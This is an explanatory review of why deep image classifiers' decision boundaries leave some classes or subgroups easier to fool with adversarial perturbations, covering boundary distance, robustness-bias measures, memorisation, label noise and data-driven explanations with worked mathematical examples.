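# Why the decision boundaries of deep networks leave some subgroups easier to attack

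## How an attack crosses a decision boundary, and what makes one group easier to attack

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into fixed classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, are learned from labelled examples. In 2013, researchers showed that a tiny, well-chosen change to a picture can make such a network misclassify it, according to the US standards agency's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

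A network can be equally accurate on two groups of pictures and still be much easier to fool on one of them. A group here is any part of a dataset that someone singles out for comparison. It may be a whole class or a subgroup, such as an age band or an ethnicity among photographs of faces.

### From pixels to a boundary

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network turns that point x into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

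$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

Changing the pixel values slightly moves the point slightly and shifts the scores. The predicted class changes when another class's score overtakes the highest one. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where their scores tie, $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. Crossing this boundary changes the predicted class only where no third class scores higher. With just two classes, one score is enough. It is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero at the decision boundary.

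An evasion attack pushes an input over that boundary. In an example from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a network classifies a photograph as "whale". Adding a faint pattern changes the classification to "turtle", though the picture looks the same to a person.

The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier with a straight boundary. Suppose the score is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, and a positive score means "whale". The input (4, 2) scores 10. The shortest path from this input to the boundary, where the score is zero, is parallel to the weight vector (3, 4). For any linear classifier with weights $w$, the length of this path is $|f(x)| / \|w\|$, which here is 10/5 = 2. Subtracting (1.2, 1.6) moves the input to (2.8, 0.4), exactly on the boundary, and moving it slightly further in the same direction changes the classification.

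A deep network's boundary is curved, so no such formula gives the exact distance. DeepFool instead replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. When there are many classes, each step goes toward the class whose boundary is nearest under this approximation, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 3 points is one unit away if the gap closes by 3 points per unit of movement, while a class that trails by only 2 points is two units away if the gap closes by 1 point per unit.

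The changes the attack finds are small. On GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, their length averaged about 0.2% of the image's, with both treated as vectors in pixel space. The attacker can also cross the boundary in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The boundary was close in all of them, and its distance grew only slowly as they added directions.

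A poisoning attack happens earlier than an evasion attack, which moves an input across a fixed boundary. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, which moves the boundary itself and makes the trained model answer wrongly.

### Distance, budget and three kinds of error

The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer:

$$d(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + r) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

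The size of an attack's change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Distances in the two norms are not interchangeable, which matters when comparing experiments.

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on both its lead in the score and how fast a change in the input can reduce that lead. A confident answer is therefore not necessarily a safe one. In a linear classifier, for example, multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't move the line where the score is zero.

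The perturbation budget, written τ or ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on a correctly classified input if d(x) is no greater than ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to split a model's errors into two parts. With y for the correct class:

- Clean error, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong: $R_{\text{clean}} = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) \neq y]$
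- Robust error, the share that are wrong already or that an attacker can make wrong within the budget: $R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr[\hat{y}(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon]$
- Boundary error, the share that the model gets right but that lie within reach of the boundary: $R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) = y \text{ and } d(x) \leq \epsilon] = R_{\text{rob}} - R_{\text{clean}}$

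Zhang and colleagues construct a case showing that clean error, boundary error and robust error can differ sharply. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that has learned every stripe perfectly has a clean error of zero. But every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%, all of it boundary error. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a boundary error of zero because no attack can change its answer, but it is useless because it is wrong half the time.

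Boundary error can also give a misleading comparison between groups. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports errors by class for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Its clean error was 11.3% on cats and 1.8% on cars. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value (8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale), the robust error was 100% for both. Subtracting clean error from robust error gives a boundary error of 88.7% for cats and 98.2% for cars, which makes cars look like the weaker class. The figure is higher for cars only because the network classified more of them correctly before the attack, which made it misclassify every image in both classes. A budget this large also hides any difference between the two classes in distance to the decision boundary. Seeing a gap between groups requires comparing them across a range of budgets.

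### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, named the gap robustness bias and gave a way to plot it. A dataset, a way of dividing it into groups, and a trained classifier together exhibit robustness bias if the members of some group are "significantly closer to (or significantly farther from) a decision boundary" than everyone else. The definition sets no threshold for "significantly", so whether a given gap counts is partly a judgement.

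Their curve is more exact. For a group P and a budget τ, it gives the share of the group that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary:

$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in P : \hat{y}(x) = y \text{ and } d(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|}$$

The curve starts at the group's accuracy when the budget is zero. It falls as the budget grows, and a steep fall means that many members are near the boundary. The group's robust error at budget τ is $1 - I_P(\tau)$, and its boundary error is the drop from the starting point to $I_P(\tau)$.

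Because the denominator counts the whole group, a low curve can reflect poor accuracy, short distances or both. Nanda and colleagues therefore also define a measure that looks only at correctly classified inputs and takes the difference between the group and everyone outside it:

$$RB(P, \tau) = \big|\Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \in P, \hat{y} = y] - \Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin P, \hat{y} = y]\big|$$

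Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of one group and 70% of the other, and in each group half of the correctly classified inputs lie beyond τ. The curves are then at 45% and 35%, but RB is zero because that half is the same share in both groups. The model is less accurate on the second group, but the inputs it classifies correctly there are no easier to attack.

The toy example in the paper instead holds accuracy fixed. Points of two classes, blue and green, lie on a plane, and each class contains both round points and crosses. Two different boundaries each separate the colours perfectly. The first has 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses within the attack budget τ of it, while the second has 30% of each. RB is therefore 0.4 for the first boundary and zero for the second. Both have zero clean error in every group, so an audit that checks only accuracy cannot detect the difference,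 however finely it breaks down the results. Nanda and colleagues point out that infinitely many boundaries produce any given level of performance on a test set, so the problem is not limited to this example.

A single robustness score for the whole dataset would only partly catch the problem. If the two shapes are equally common, the biased boundary exposes 50% of all points and the other boundary exposes 30%, so an overall score would rank the boundaries correctly. But it could not distinguish a boundary that exposes 70% of one shape and 30% of the other from one that exposes 50% of each. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) found the same masking in real models. It split the overall robustness scores of 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, into one score per class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models. The overall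 score is exactly the weighted average of the class scores, so measuring it more precisely would not have revealed this.

Breaking the results down by class may not be enough either. In the slides for *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) drew another toy case in which half of the red points and half of the blue points are safe at the chosen budget, so the two classes look equally robust. But two thirds of the circles are safe, compared with only one third of the crosses. Whether an auditor finds a gap therefore depends on which groups they compare.

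With photographs of people, that choice depends on which labels the dataset has. This research often uses two sets of faces. UTKFace, from the research group AICIP, has over 20,000 faces with labels for age, gender and five categories of ethnicity, which an algorithm estimated and a person then checked. Adience has 26,580 photos of 2,284 people from Flickr albums, with labels for gender and eight age groups, according to its home page, *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*. In both, the network usually predicts the age group, so subgroups defined by ethnicity or gender include faces from different classes.

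In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a change of L2 size 0.5 altered the predicted age group for a UTKFace photograph labeled "black" and "female", but a change of the same size did not alter the prediction for one labeled "white" and "male". The two photographs illustrate the harm but don't show how common it is. Nanda and colleagues regard predicting age from a face as a flawed task, and use such datasets only to demonstrate the measurement.

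Boundary distance measures the smallest change that would push an input across the boundary, but real attackers may not look for the smallest change. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing webpage detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than searching for the smallest change. A group close to the boundary has less margin against small changes in general, including random noise, but its distance does not predict how often anyone will attack it.

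### Three explanations and the questions that divide them

Part of the literature suggests that one group ends up closer to the boundary because of the boundary's learned shape. Many boundaries fit the data equally well, and training produces one that happens to run close to some groups, perhaps because it is intricate or bends sharply near them. A boundary's curvature is how sharply it bends near a point, and a flat boundary has a curvature of zero.

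Another view is that the data itself makes some groups easier to attack. These groups are more spread out or overlap more with their neighbours, so any reasonable boundary would have to pass close to them.

The remaining explanation concerns the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. The suspected cause is mainly adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered by an attack so that it learns to resist them. If the objective is the average error over the whole dataset, training may reduce that error by moving the boundary towards some groups and away from others.

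These can all be true at once. Nanda and colleagues blame both the data and the complexity of the boundary, and Xu and colleagues combine unequal difficulty with the effect of adversarial training. The explanations do lead to different expectations, however, and five questions bring these out:

- Are the same groups weak in every network? If the data is responsible they should be, and if the learned boundary is, the weak group should change from one network to another.
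- Do weak groups sit beside more sharply curved stretches of boundary, or would a flat boundary leave them just as exposed?
- Does a network with more capacity, meaning one that can fit a more intricate function, make a subgroup easier to corrupt through poisoned training data?
- Do findings about classes such as "cat" carry over to groups of people, which are usually not the classes the network learns to predict?
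- When an intervention narrows the gap, did it work by changing the boundary's shape, the data or the objective, and what did it cost the other groups?

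## The view that the network's learned boundary creates the weak groups

The argument that the boundary creates the weak groups has four steps. First, training does little to constrain the boundary in the space between training examples. Second, in thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be far from an image in most directions and very near in a few. Third, many images can share those few directions. Fourth, a handful of examples may determine where the boundary lies for a rare group. Theorems or experiments support each step for networks in general, but the link to weak groups is mostly inferred.

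### Many boundaries fit the same data

Training teaches a network to classify the training images correctly but doesn't directly constrain how it classifies the points in between, which make up almost all of the input space. Many different boundaries can therefore be equally accurate. Nanda and colleagues suggest choosing one that stays as far as possible from the examples, which standard training doesn't guarantee.

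Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, showed that equally accurate networks can place their boundaries at very different distances from the data. They built 10,000 points in 100 dimensions that a network can separate in two ways. Along one direction, the two classes alternate in bands ten units apart, so a boundary between the bands can stay up to five units from every point. Along another, a small offset ε lets one straight cut separate the classes, but the cut has to pass within about ε of the points. When the offset was below 0.2, the network used the bands and almost ignored the offset. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, even though changing the training data by a fraction of a unit had replaced a boundary that had room for a five-unit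 margin with one about half a unit from the points.

They also tried this on real images. They took a network with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, picked 100 training images at random, altered each with the smallest change that fooled the network, kept the correct labels and trained the network a little further. Accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks, but changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images. The 100 images were a random sample, not a meaningful group. But if training can widen the margin around 100 chosen images without changing accuracy, it could presumably also widen the margin around 100 images of one group, or fail to widen it for that group.

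Two other results in the paper show constraints on which boundary a network learns. Rerunning the 100-dimensional experiment from a different random start gave the same outcome, so the data and the training method together determined which of the two boundaries the network learned. The boundary also forms only along features that help to tell the classes apart. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the fine and coarse detail in every image of MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the directions in which the boundary was near largely swapped too. The data therefore determines much of where a boundary can come close to the images, although accuracy doesn't determine how close it comes.

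### Near in a few directions, far in most

An image can be close to the boundary and still keep its predicted class under a lot of random noise. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d(x) in a space of D dimensions, a step of length t in a random direction moves the image toward it by only about t/√D, because the step is spread over all D axes. A random step must therefore be about √D · d(x) long to reach the boundary.

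A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 dimensions, so √D is about 55. If the distance d(x) from the image to the nearest point of the boundary is 0.2, a step in a random direction has to be about 11 units long to reach the boundary. An attacker who can search within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions needs a change of only about √(D/m) · d(x), which is about 2 units when m is 1% of D.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that nearly the same relation holds for curved boundaries, as long as they don't bend too much. To measure the bend, they fit balls against the boundary. At each boundary point, find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely inside one class's region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary is q, and the curvature is

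$$\kappa = \frac{1}{q}$$

A ball of any size can touch a flat boundary without crossing it, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. A boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R.

For two classes, and leaving out factors that are close to 1 when m is in the hundreds or more, the result is that if

$$\kappa \, d(x) \leq 0.2\,\frac{m}{D}$$

then, with high probability, the shortest successful change within the random subspace, written $d_m(x)$, satisfies

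$$0.875\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\; d(x) \;\leq\; d_m(x) \;\leq\; 1.45\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\; d(x)$$

The condition is strict, and it becomes stricter as m shrinks. When m is 1% of D, the smallest ball's radius must be at least 500 times the image's distance from the boundary.

Real networks nevertheless behaved as if they met the curvature condition. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each, and compared the measured distances with the √(D/m) prediction. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the search was limited to a hundredth of the dimensions. They concluded that the boundaries bend very little near images, except where the boundaries with two other classes meet. This evidence is indirect, because the curvature κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions and they looked at two-dimensional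 slices instead.

None of this work compares groups, and the theorem doesn't explain why d(x) is smaller for one image than for another. It does suggest why a gap between groups could go unnoticed. Suppose one group's members typically lie 0.1 from the boundary and another's lie 0.2 away. Random noise would need a length of about 5.5 to fool the network on the first group and 11 on the second, so both groups would seem robust in a test with moderate noise. An attacker would still need only half as large a change for the first group. This can happen even with a flat boundary, which leaves a group just as exposed as a curved one at the same distance.

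### Bends that many images share

Different images can share dangerous directions, so an attacker does not always need to compute a new change for each one. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains why a single small change can fool a network on most images.

Picture an image one unit from the boundary, and a sideways step that runs parallel to the nearest stretch of it. If the boundary is flat, the step never reaches it. If the boundary curls around the image like the inside of a bowl, the step soon hits the wall. Now suppose that near almost every image the boundary curls this way, tightly enough to fit inside a circle of radius 1/κ, along most directions of one shared subspace of m dimensions. Then a single change exists that fools most images, and its length is roughly

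$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

This estimate leaves out a factor that depends on the share of images the attacker wants to fool. With m = 100 and κ = 0.04, the perturbation is about 7.5 times as long as the distance to the boundary. With a sharper bend, κ = 0.25, it is about 2.4 times as long. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation in a random direction on CIFAR-10 would have to be about 55 times as long as that distance.

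To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 training images to find the directions in which the decision boundary of LeNet, a small network, curved most on average near those images. They then drew random changes from the subspace spanned by those directions, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. These changes fooled the network on nearly 85% of images it had not trained on. An earlier method needed at least 2,000 images to reach a comparable rate. The curved directions also partly coincided with those of a second network with a different design, which is a hint that the same images might be weak in both.

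Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, reconciled this with the 2016 finding that boundaries are nearly flat. They measured the boundary's curvature in every direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it was almost flat in most directions but noticeably curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The team then measured how much of a typical attack's length lay within the 200 most curved shared directions. The share was 0.64 and 0.60 for attacks on two networks, compared with 0.25 for random noise, which is what chance predicts for 200 of 3,072 dimensions.

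If the boundary curved tightly around one group's members along directions they shared, an attacker could compute one small change from a few members' images and use it on the rest without needing their images beforehand. That would be a more practical threat than a short distance to the boundary alone.

The experiments don't show that any group is in this position. The 85% is an average over all images, and a group that makes up a tenth of them could have any fooling rate from 0% to 100% without contradicting it. For simplicity, the proof also sets every image's distance to the boundary to the same value, which removes the difference that robustness bias describes. Bends in the boundary that all images share make every group vulnerable. To produce a gap between groups, the boundary would have to curve more sharply around some groups than others, or along directions that only some groups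 share.

### Why a network may have to memorise a rare group

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many will have exactly one example in the training set.

A single example like this might come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, which is common enough to matter for new data, or it might be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that fitting it brings no real benefit. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner has to fit both to avoid missing the first. Since it can't infer their labels from the other examples, it has to memorise them. Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the network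 classifies it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it.

The price of not memorising is

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{best possible error} + c \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen examples not fitted}]$$

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The constant c is simply the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it turned up. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each unfitted example then costs at least 0.47/n in error. About 17% of examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them well ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

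One example can matter this much only if the network's answer on it carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling. It is natural for methods that compare a new input with its nearest neighbours. Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers, but argues only that it is likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far related proofs extend to more typical datasets.

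Feldman argues that memorisation improves accuracy on rare groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that it can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. Extending the argument from accuracy to attacks is an inference. Hundreds of examples of a common group hold the boundary back on all sides. If a group has only one example, the boundary only has to go around that point, and how much room it leaves depends on the training method.

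A small experiment by Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, comes closest to showing that the learned boundary creates the weak groups. They placed red and blue circles of different sizes on a plane and trained two networks, one wide and shallow, the other narrower and deeper. They drew training points evenly across the circles' area, so the small circles, which stood for rare subpopulations, got fewer points. Standard training classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of the small ones. Adversarial training widened the margins around the larger circles but misclassified the small ones. Because the rare groups were also physically small, the experiment can't separate the effect of having few examples from that of occupying little space.

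### What a memorised wrong label does to its neighbours

A memorised label does the most obvious damage when it is wrong. If a network has learned to classify one particular cat image as a dog, there is a small "dog" region among the cat images, and an attacker can alter nearby cat images so that they fall inside it.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this with two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to these images, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network to fit every label. With enough noise in the images, clean error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while robust error jumped. When the images had so little noise that the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels, both errors stayed low. The successful attacks also clustered around the mislabelled training points of the opposite class, as the explanation predicts. On the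 full MNIST set, robust error again rose much faster than clean error as they randomised more labels.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proved that if every region has some label noise, a method that fits all its training labels will, as the data grows, misclassify points arbitrarily close to every input. In that limit every group is vulnerable, so the result can't explain why some groups are easier to attack than others.

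Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, give a version for finite data that one can apply to a single group. Let the group make up a share p of the data, let η be the share of wrong labels, and let N be the number of balls, with a radius of half the attack budget, that it takes to cover the group. For a two-class problem, if the number of training examples n satisfies

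$$n \;\geq\; \frac{8N}{p\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability 1 − δ any classifier that fits every training label has a robust error of at least 25% on that group. The guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model.

If a group makes up 1% of the data, 5% of labels are wrong, and δ = 0.05, about 59,000 training examples are enough for the theorem to apply when the group is compact enough for one ball to cover. About 590 of those examples come from the group, and 30 of the 590 have wrong labels. If covering the group takes 1,000 balls, the number of training examples rises to about 170 million. So as the training set grows, the theorem applies first to compact, densely sampled groups, whereas Feldman's argument brings to mind rare, scattered ones.

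Paleka and Sanyal estimate that applying the guarantee to the whole space of possible MNIST images would take more than 10^784 examples, yet the effect already appears with 50,000. They attribute the difference to the shapes that networks tend to learn, and illustrate this with a toy problem in which two families of classifiers fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. One family cuts a tiny hole around each wrong label and stays robust. The other can only fit a wrong label by adding a T-shaped region, whose broad top lies close enough to the correctly labelled neighbours to make them all vulnerable to attack. Since the data and training accuracy are the same, the difference in robustness comes from the shape of the boundary. Their claim that real networks resemble the second family is partly conjecture.

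Wrong labels do less harm on average when they fall in rare subpopulations. Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which half the data falls in a few common subpopulations and half in a great many rare ones. Uniform label noise makes a large share of the data vulnerable for any classifier that fits it. The same amount of noise confined to the rare half can leave almost all the data safe, because each wrong label endangers only its few neighbours. They also tested CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, mostly on atypical images. A network that fitted every label was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while random errors at the same rate did more harm. However, these results are averages over the whole dataset, and a rare subpopulation that contains a memorised wrong label can be badly exposed with little effect on the average.

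### Too intricate, or too simple?

Nanda and colleagues attribute the weak groups to both the data and the "highly complex nature" of the learned boundary. They support the boundary's role by showing that some groups are weak in one network but not in another. This evidence supports a role for the learned model, but not specifically for its complexity, which they did not measure. They also found that some classes were clearly closer to the boundary than others in multinomial logistic regression, a simple model with flat boundaries.

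Sanyal and colleagues argue that standard boundaries are often too simple. They trained three networks on coloured blobs in a plane and compared them with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the class of the closest training example. The networks' boundaries were much simpler than the rule's winding boundary and passed closer to the blobs.

Sanyal and colleagues then tried giving a network more detail about subgroups. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes that fall into 20 broad ones. They trained one network on the broad classes and another on the narrow classes, then added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The second network had a lower robust error at every budget. They reported only the overall error, so it isn't known whether the weakest subgroups gained most. If those subgroups did, they were weak because the boundary cut straight past them when it could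 have gone around them. A group with a few memorised examples might have the opposite problem, a boundary that wraps too tightly around those examples.

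## The view that some groups are harder in the data itself

On the data-based view, some groups are easier to attack because their data is more spread out or overlaps more with that of neighbouring groups. A better training method can fix a badly placed boundary, but much of the gap between groups would remain however much training improved, because even the best possible classifier would have it.

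Results on CIFAR-10 hint that some classes are harder in the data itself. None of the classes is rare, yet the ordinarily trained network that Xu and colleagues tested made far more errors on cats than on cars, and misclassified 10.0% of dogs but only 3.5% of ships. Cats and dogs are easy to confuse, and "cat" is the weakest class in most of the leaderboard models that Shah and colleagues scored.

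### Two bell curves with unequal spread

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show that unequal difficulty is enough to produce a gap. There are two equally common classes, and each input has D features. Every feature follows a bell curve, with mean −μ in class A and μ in class B. The standard deviation is σ in A and Kσ in B, where K is greater than 1, so B is more spread out. Their Theorem 1 gives the clean errors of the best linear classifier, meaning the one with the lowest average clean error:

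$$\text{error}_A = \Phi\big(a - K\sqrt{a^2 + q}\big), \qquad \text{error}_B = \Phi\big(\sqrt{a^2 + q} - Ka\big)$$

$$a = \frac{2\sqrt{D}\,\mu}{(K^2 - 1)\,\sigma}, \qquad q = \frac{2 \ln K}{K^2 - 1}$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The bracketed expression for B exceeds the one for A by $(K+1)(\sqrt{a^2+q} - a)$, which is positive because q is positive. The more spread-out class therefore always has the higher clean error.

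Take a single feature, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in class A, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in class B. The classifier is then just a threshold t, with the answer "A" below it and "B" above it. The best threshold is the point between the means where the two curves are equally high, since moving it either way would add more errors than it removes. Setting the heights equal gives

$$3t^2 + 20t + 12 - 8\ln 2 = 0$$

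and t is about −0.34. (The other solution, near −6.3, is where B becomes the likelier class again because of its wide tail, but almost no inputs lie beyond it.) The threshold is 1.66 standard deviations from A's mean and only 1.17 from B's, so it misclassifies about 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B.

This boundary is a single point, with no bends and no fitting to individual examples, and no other threshold has a lower average clean error. A gap between groups therefore doesn't require a complex boundary. Xu and colleagues also sampled points from two such classes in two dimensions, and both logistic regression and a small neural network misclassified more of the spread-out class.

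Spread matters only to the extent that the classes overlap. If the means are 8 units apart instead of 4, the clean errors fall to about 0.2% and 0.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 7.3 percentage points to less than 0.3. *DAFA* (2024) proved for a related model that the gap in errors between two classes is larger when the classes are closer together, with both ordinary and adversarial training.

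### Which class is easier to attack?

Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. Adversarial training and fairness constraints would shift the threshold, in opposite directions according to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), but here it stays at −0.34 for now. The classifier then fails on members of A above −0.84 and members of B below 0.16. Robust error is about 12.3% for A and 17.9% for B, so B looks like the weaker class.

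But most of B's robust error was there before the attack. Subtracting the clean errors leaves a boundary error of 7.5 points for A and 5.8 for B, so by this measure A is the weaker class. The ranking also depends on the budget:

| Budget | Robust error, A | Robust error, B | Boundary error, A | Boundary error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
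| 1.0 | 25.5% | 25.1% | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.6% | 33.7% | 38.8% | 21.6% |

The two curves are equally high at the threshold, so a tiny budget exposes almost the same share of each class. A's curve then climbs faster because its members are packed more tightly, so a larger budget exposes a larger share of A than of the other class. Once the budget passes about 0.98, A also has the higher robust error.

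A is also the more exposed class under Nanda and colleagues' measure of robustness bias, which counts only correctly classified inputs. About 7.8% of A's correctly classified members lie within 0.5 of the threshold, compared with 6.6% of B's. So the "harder" class, which for Xu and colleagues means the one with the higher clean error, need not be the one closer to the boundary. Robust error measures how often a system fails a group under attack, and boundary error measures how much of that failure the attacker causes.

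The two measures can differ completely. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) proved that if one bell-curve class becomes extremely thin in some direction while the other keeps its spread in every direction, almost every member of the thin class ends up arbitrarily close to the best possible boundary, because a small step off the thin class makes the other class more likely.

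In the one-feature example, suppose A's standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.01. The best classifier that can use two thresholds then labels a point "A" only if it falls in an interval about 0.08 wide around −2. On clean data, it misclassifies about 0.01% of A and 0.2% of B. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can fool it on every member of A and on less than 1% of B. Under a data-based explanation, the compact group can therefore be easier to attack than the spread-out one.

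Richardson and Weiss found that uneven spread matters for image-like data too. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to photographs of faces and drew new, slightly blurry faces from these mixtures, which let them compute the best possible classifier. When the noise around the faces was the same throughout, fooling the best male/female classifier took an average change of L2 size 3.3, which visibly altered the face. When they added a much more widely scattered component to each class, a change of 0.9, which people could hardly see, was enough. Because both classes received this component, the result shows that data can make the best classifier fragile, but not that it makes one group more fragile than another.

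### A cost that remains even with perfect knowledge

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the lowest possible clean error, averaged over the two classes, is about 8.5%. With a budget of 0.5, the lowest average robust error any threshold can achieve is about 14.6%. More data or better training couldn't remove the extra error of about 6 points, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of both curves.

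Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how large this cost can be for a broad family of two-class problems. They define the adversarial excess of a classifier f, written $E_\epsilon(f)$, as its robust error at budget ε minus the lowest clean error that any classifier could achieve. For every classifier and every distribution,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[E_0(f) + B_\epsilon(f)\big] \;\leq\; E_\epsilon(f) \;\leq\; E_0(f) + B_\epsilon(f)$$

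where $E_0(f)$ is the classifier's avoidable clean error and $B_\epsilon(f)$ is the share of inputs for which a change within the budget can switch the answer. Unlike boundary error, $B_\epsilon(f)$ also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

Their main result is a minimax rate. It takes the learning method that does best on the distribution that is worst for it, and describes how the expected excess depends on the number of training examples n and the budget. Up to constant factors, it is

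$$n^{-\bar\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\bar\beta + D)} + \psi(\epsilon)$$

The first term shrinks toward zero as the training set size n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. For the worst distributions in the family, a loss of order ψ(ε) remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs fill a D-dimensional unit cube, with a density that stays between two positive constants, and the attacker's budget is an L2 distance.
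- The probability that an input belongs to the first class varies smoothly across the cube. The smoothness can differ by direction. Its harmonic mean is $\bar\beta$, and β is its value in the roughest direction.
- Few inputs are ambiguous. The share whose class probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$.
- The exponents satisfy $\alpha\bar\beta \leq D$ and $\alpha \min(1, \beta_{\max}) \leq 1$, where $\beta_{\max}$ is the smoothness in the smoothest direction.

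When αβ is less than 1, the lasting cost is

$$\psi(\epsilon) = \epsilon^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$$

Otherwise ψ is proportional to ε, with an extra logarithmic factor when αβ = 1 and β > 1. When β = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, the exponent is 3/4, so halving ε reduces ψ by only about 40%. Extra smoothness in the other directions speeds up learning but doesn't change the order of ψ.

The proof uses short stretches of the input space where the more likely class switches from one to the other. On each stretch, a classifier can either give one answer throughout and be wrong on part of it, or change its answer at the switch and leave every input within ε of the switch open to attack. The worst distributions contain many such stretches.

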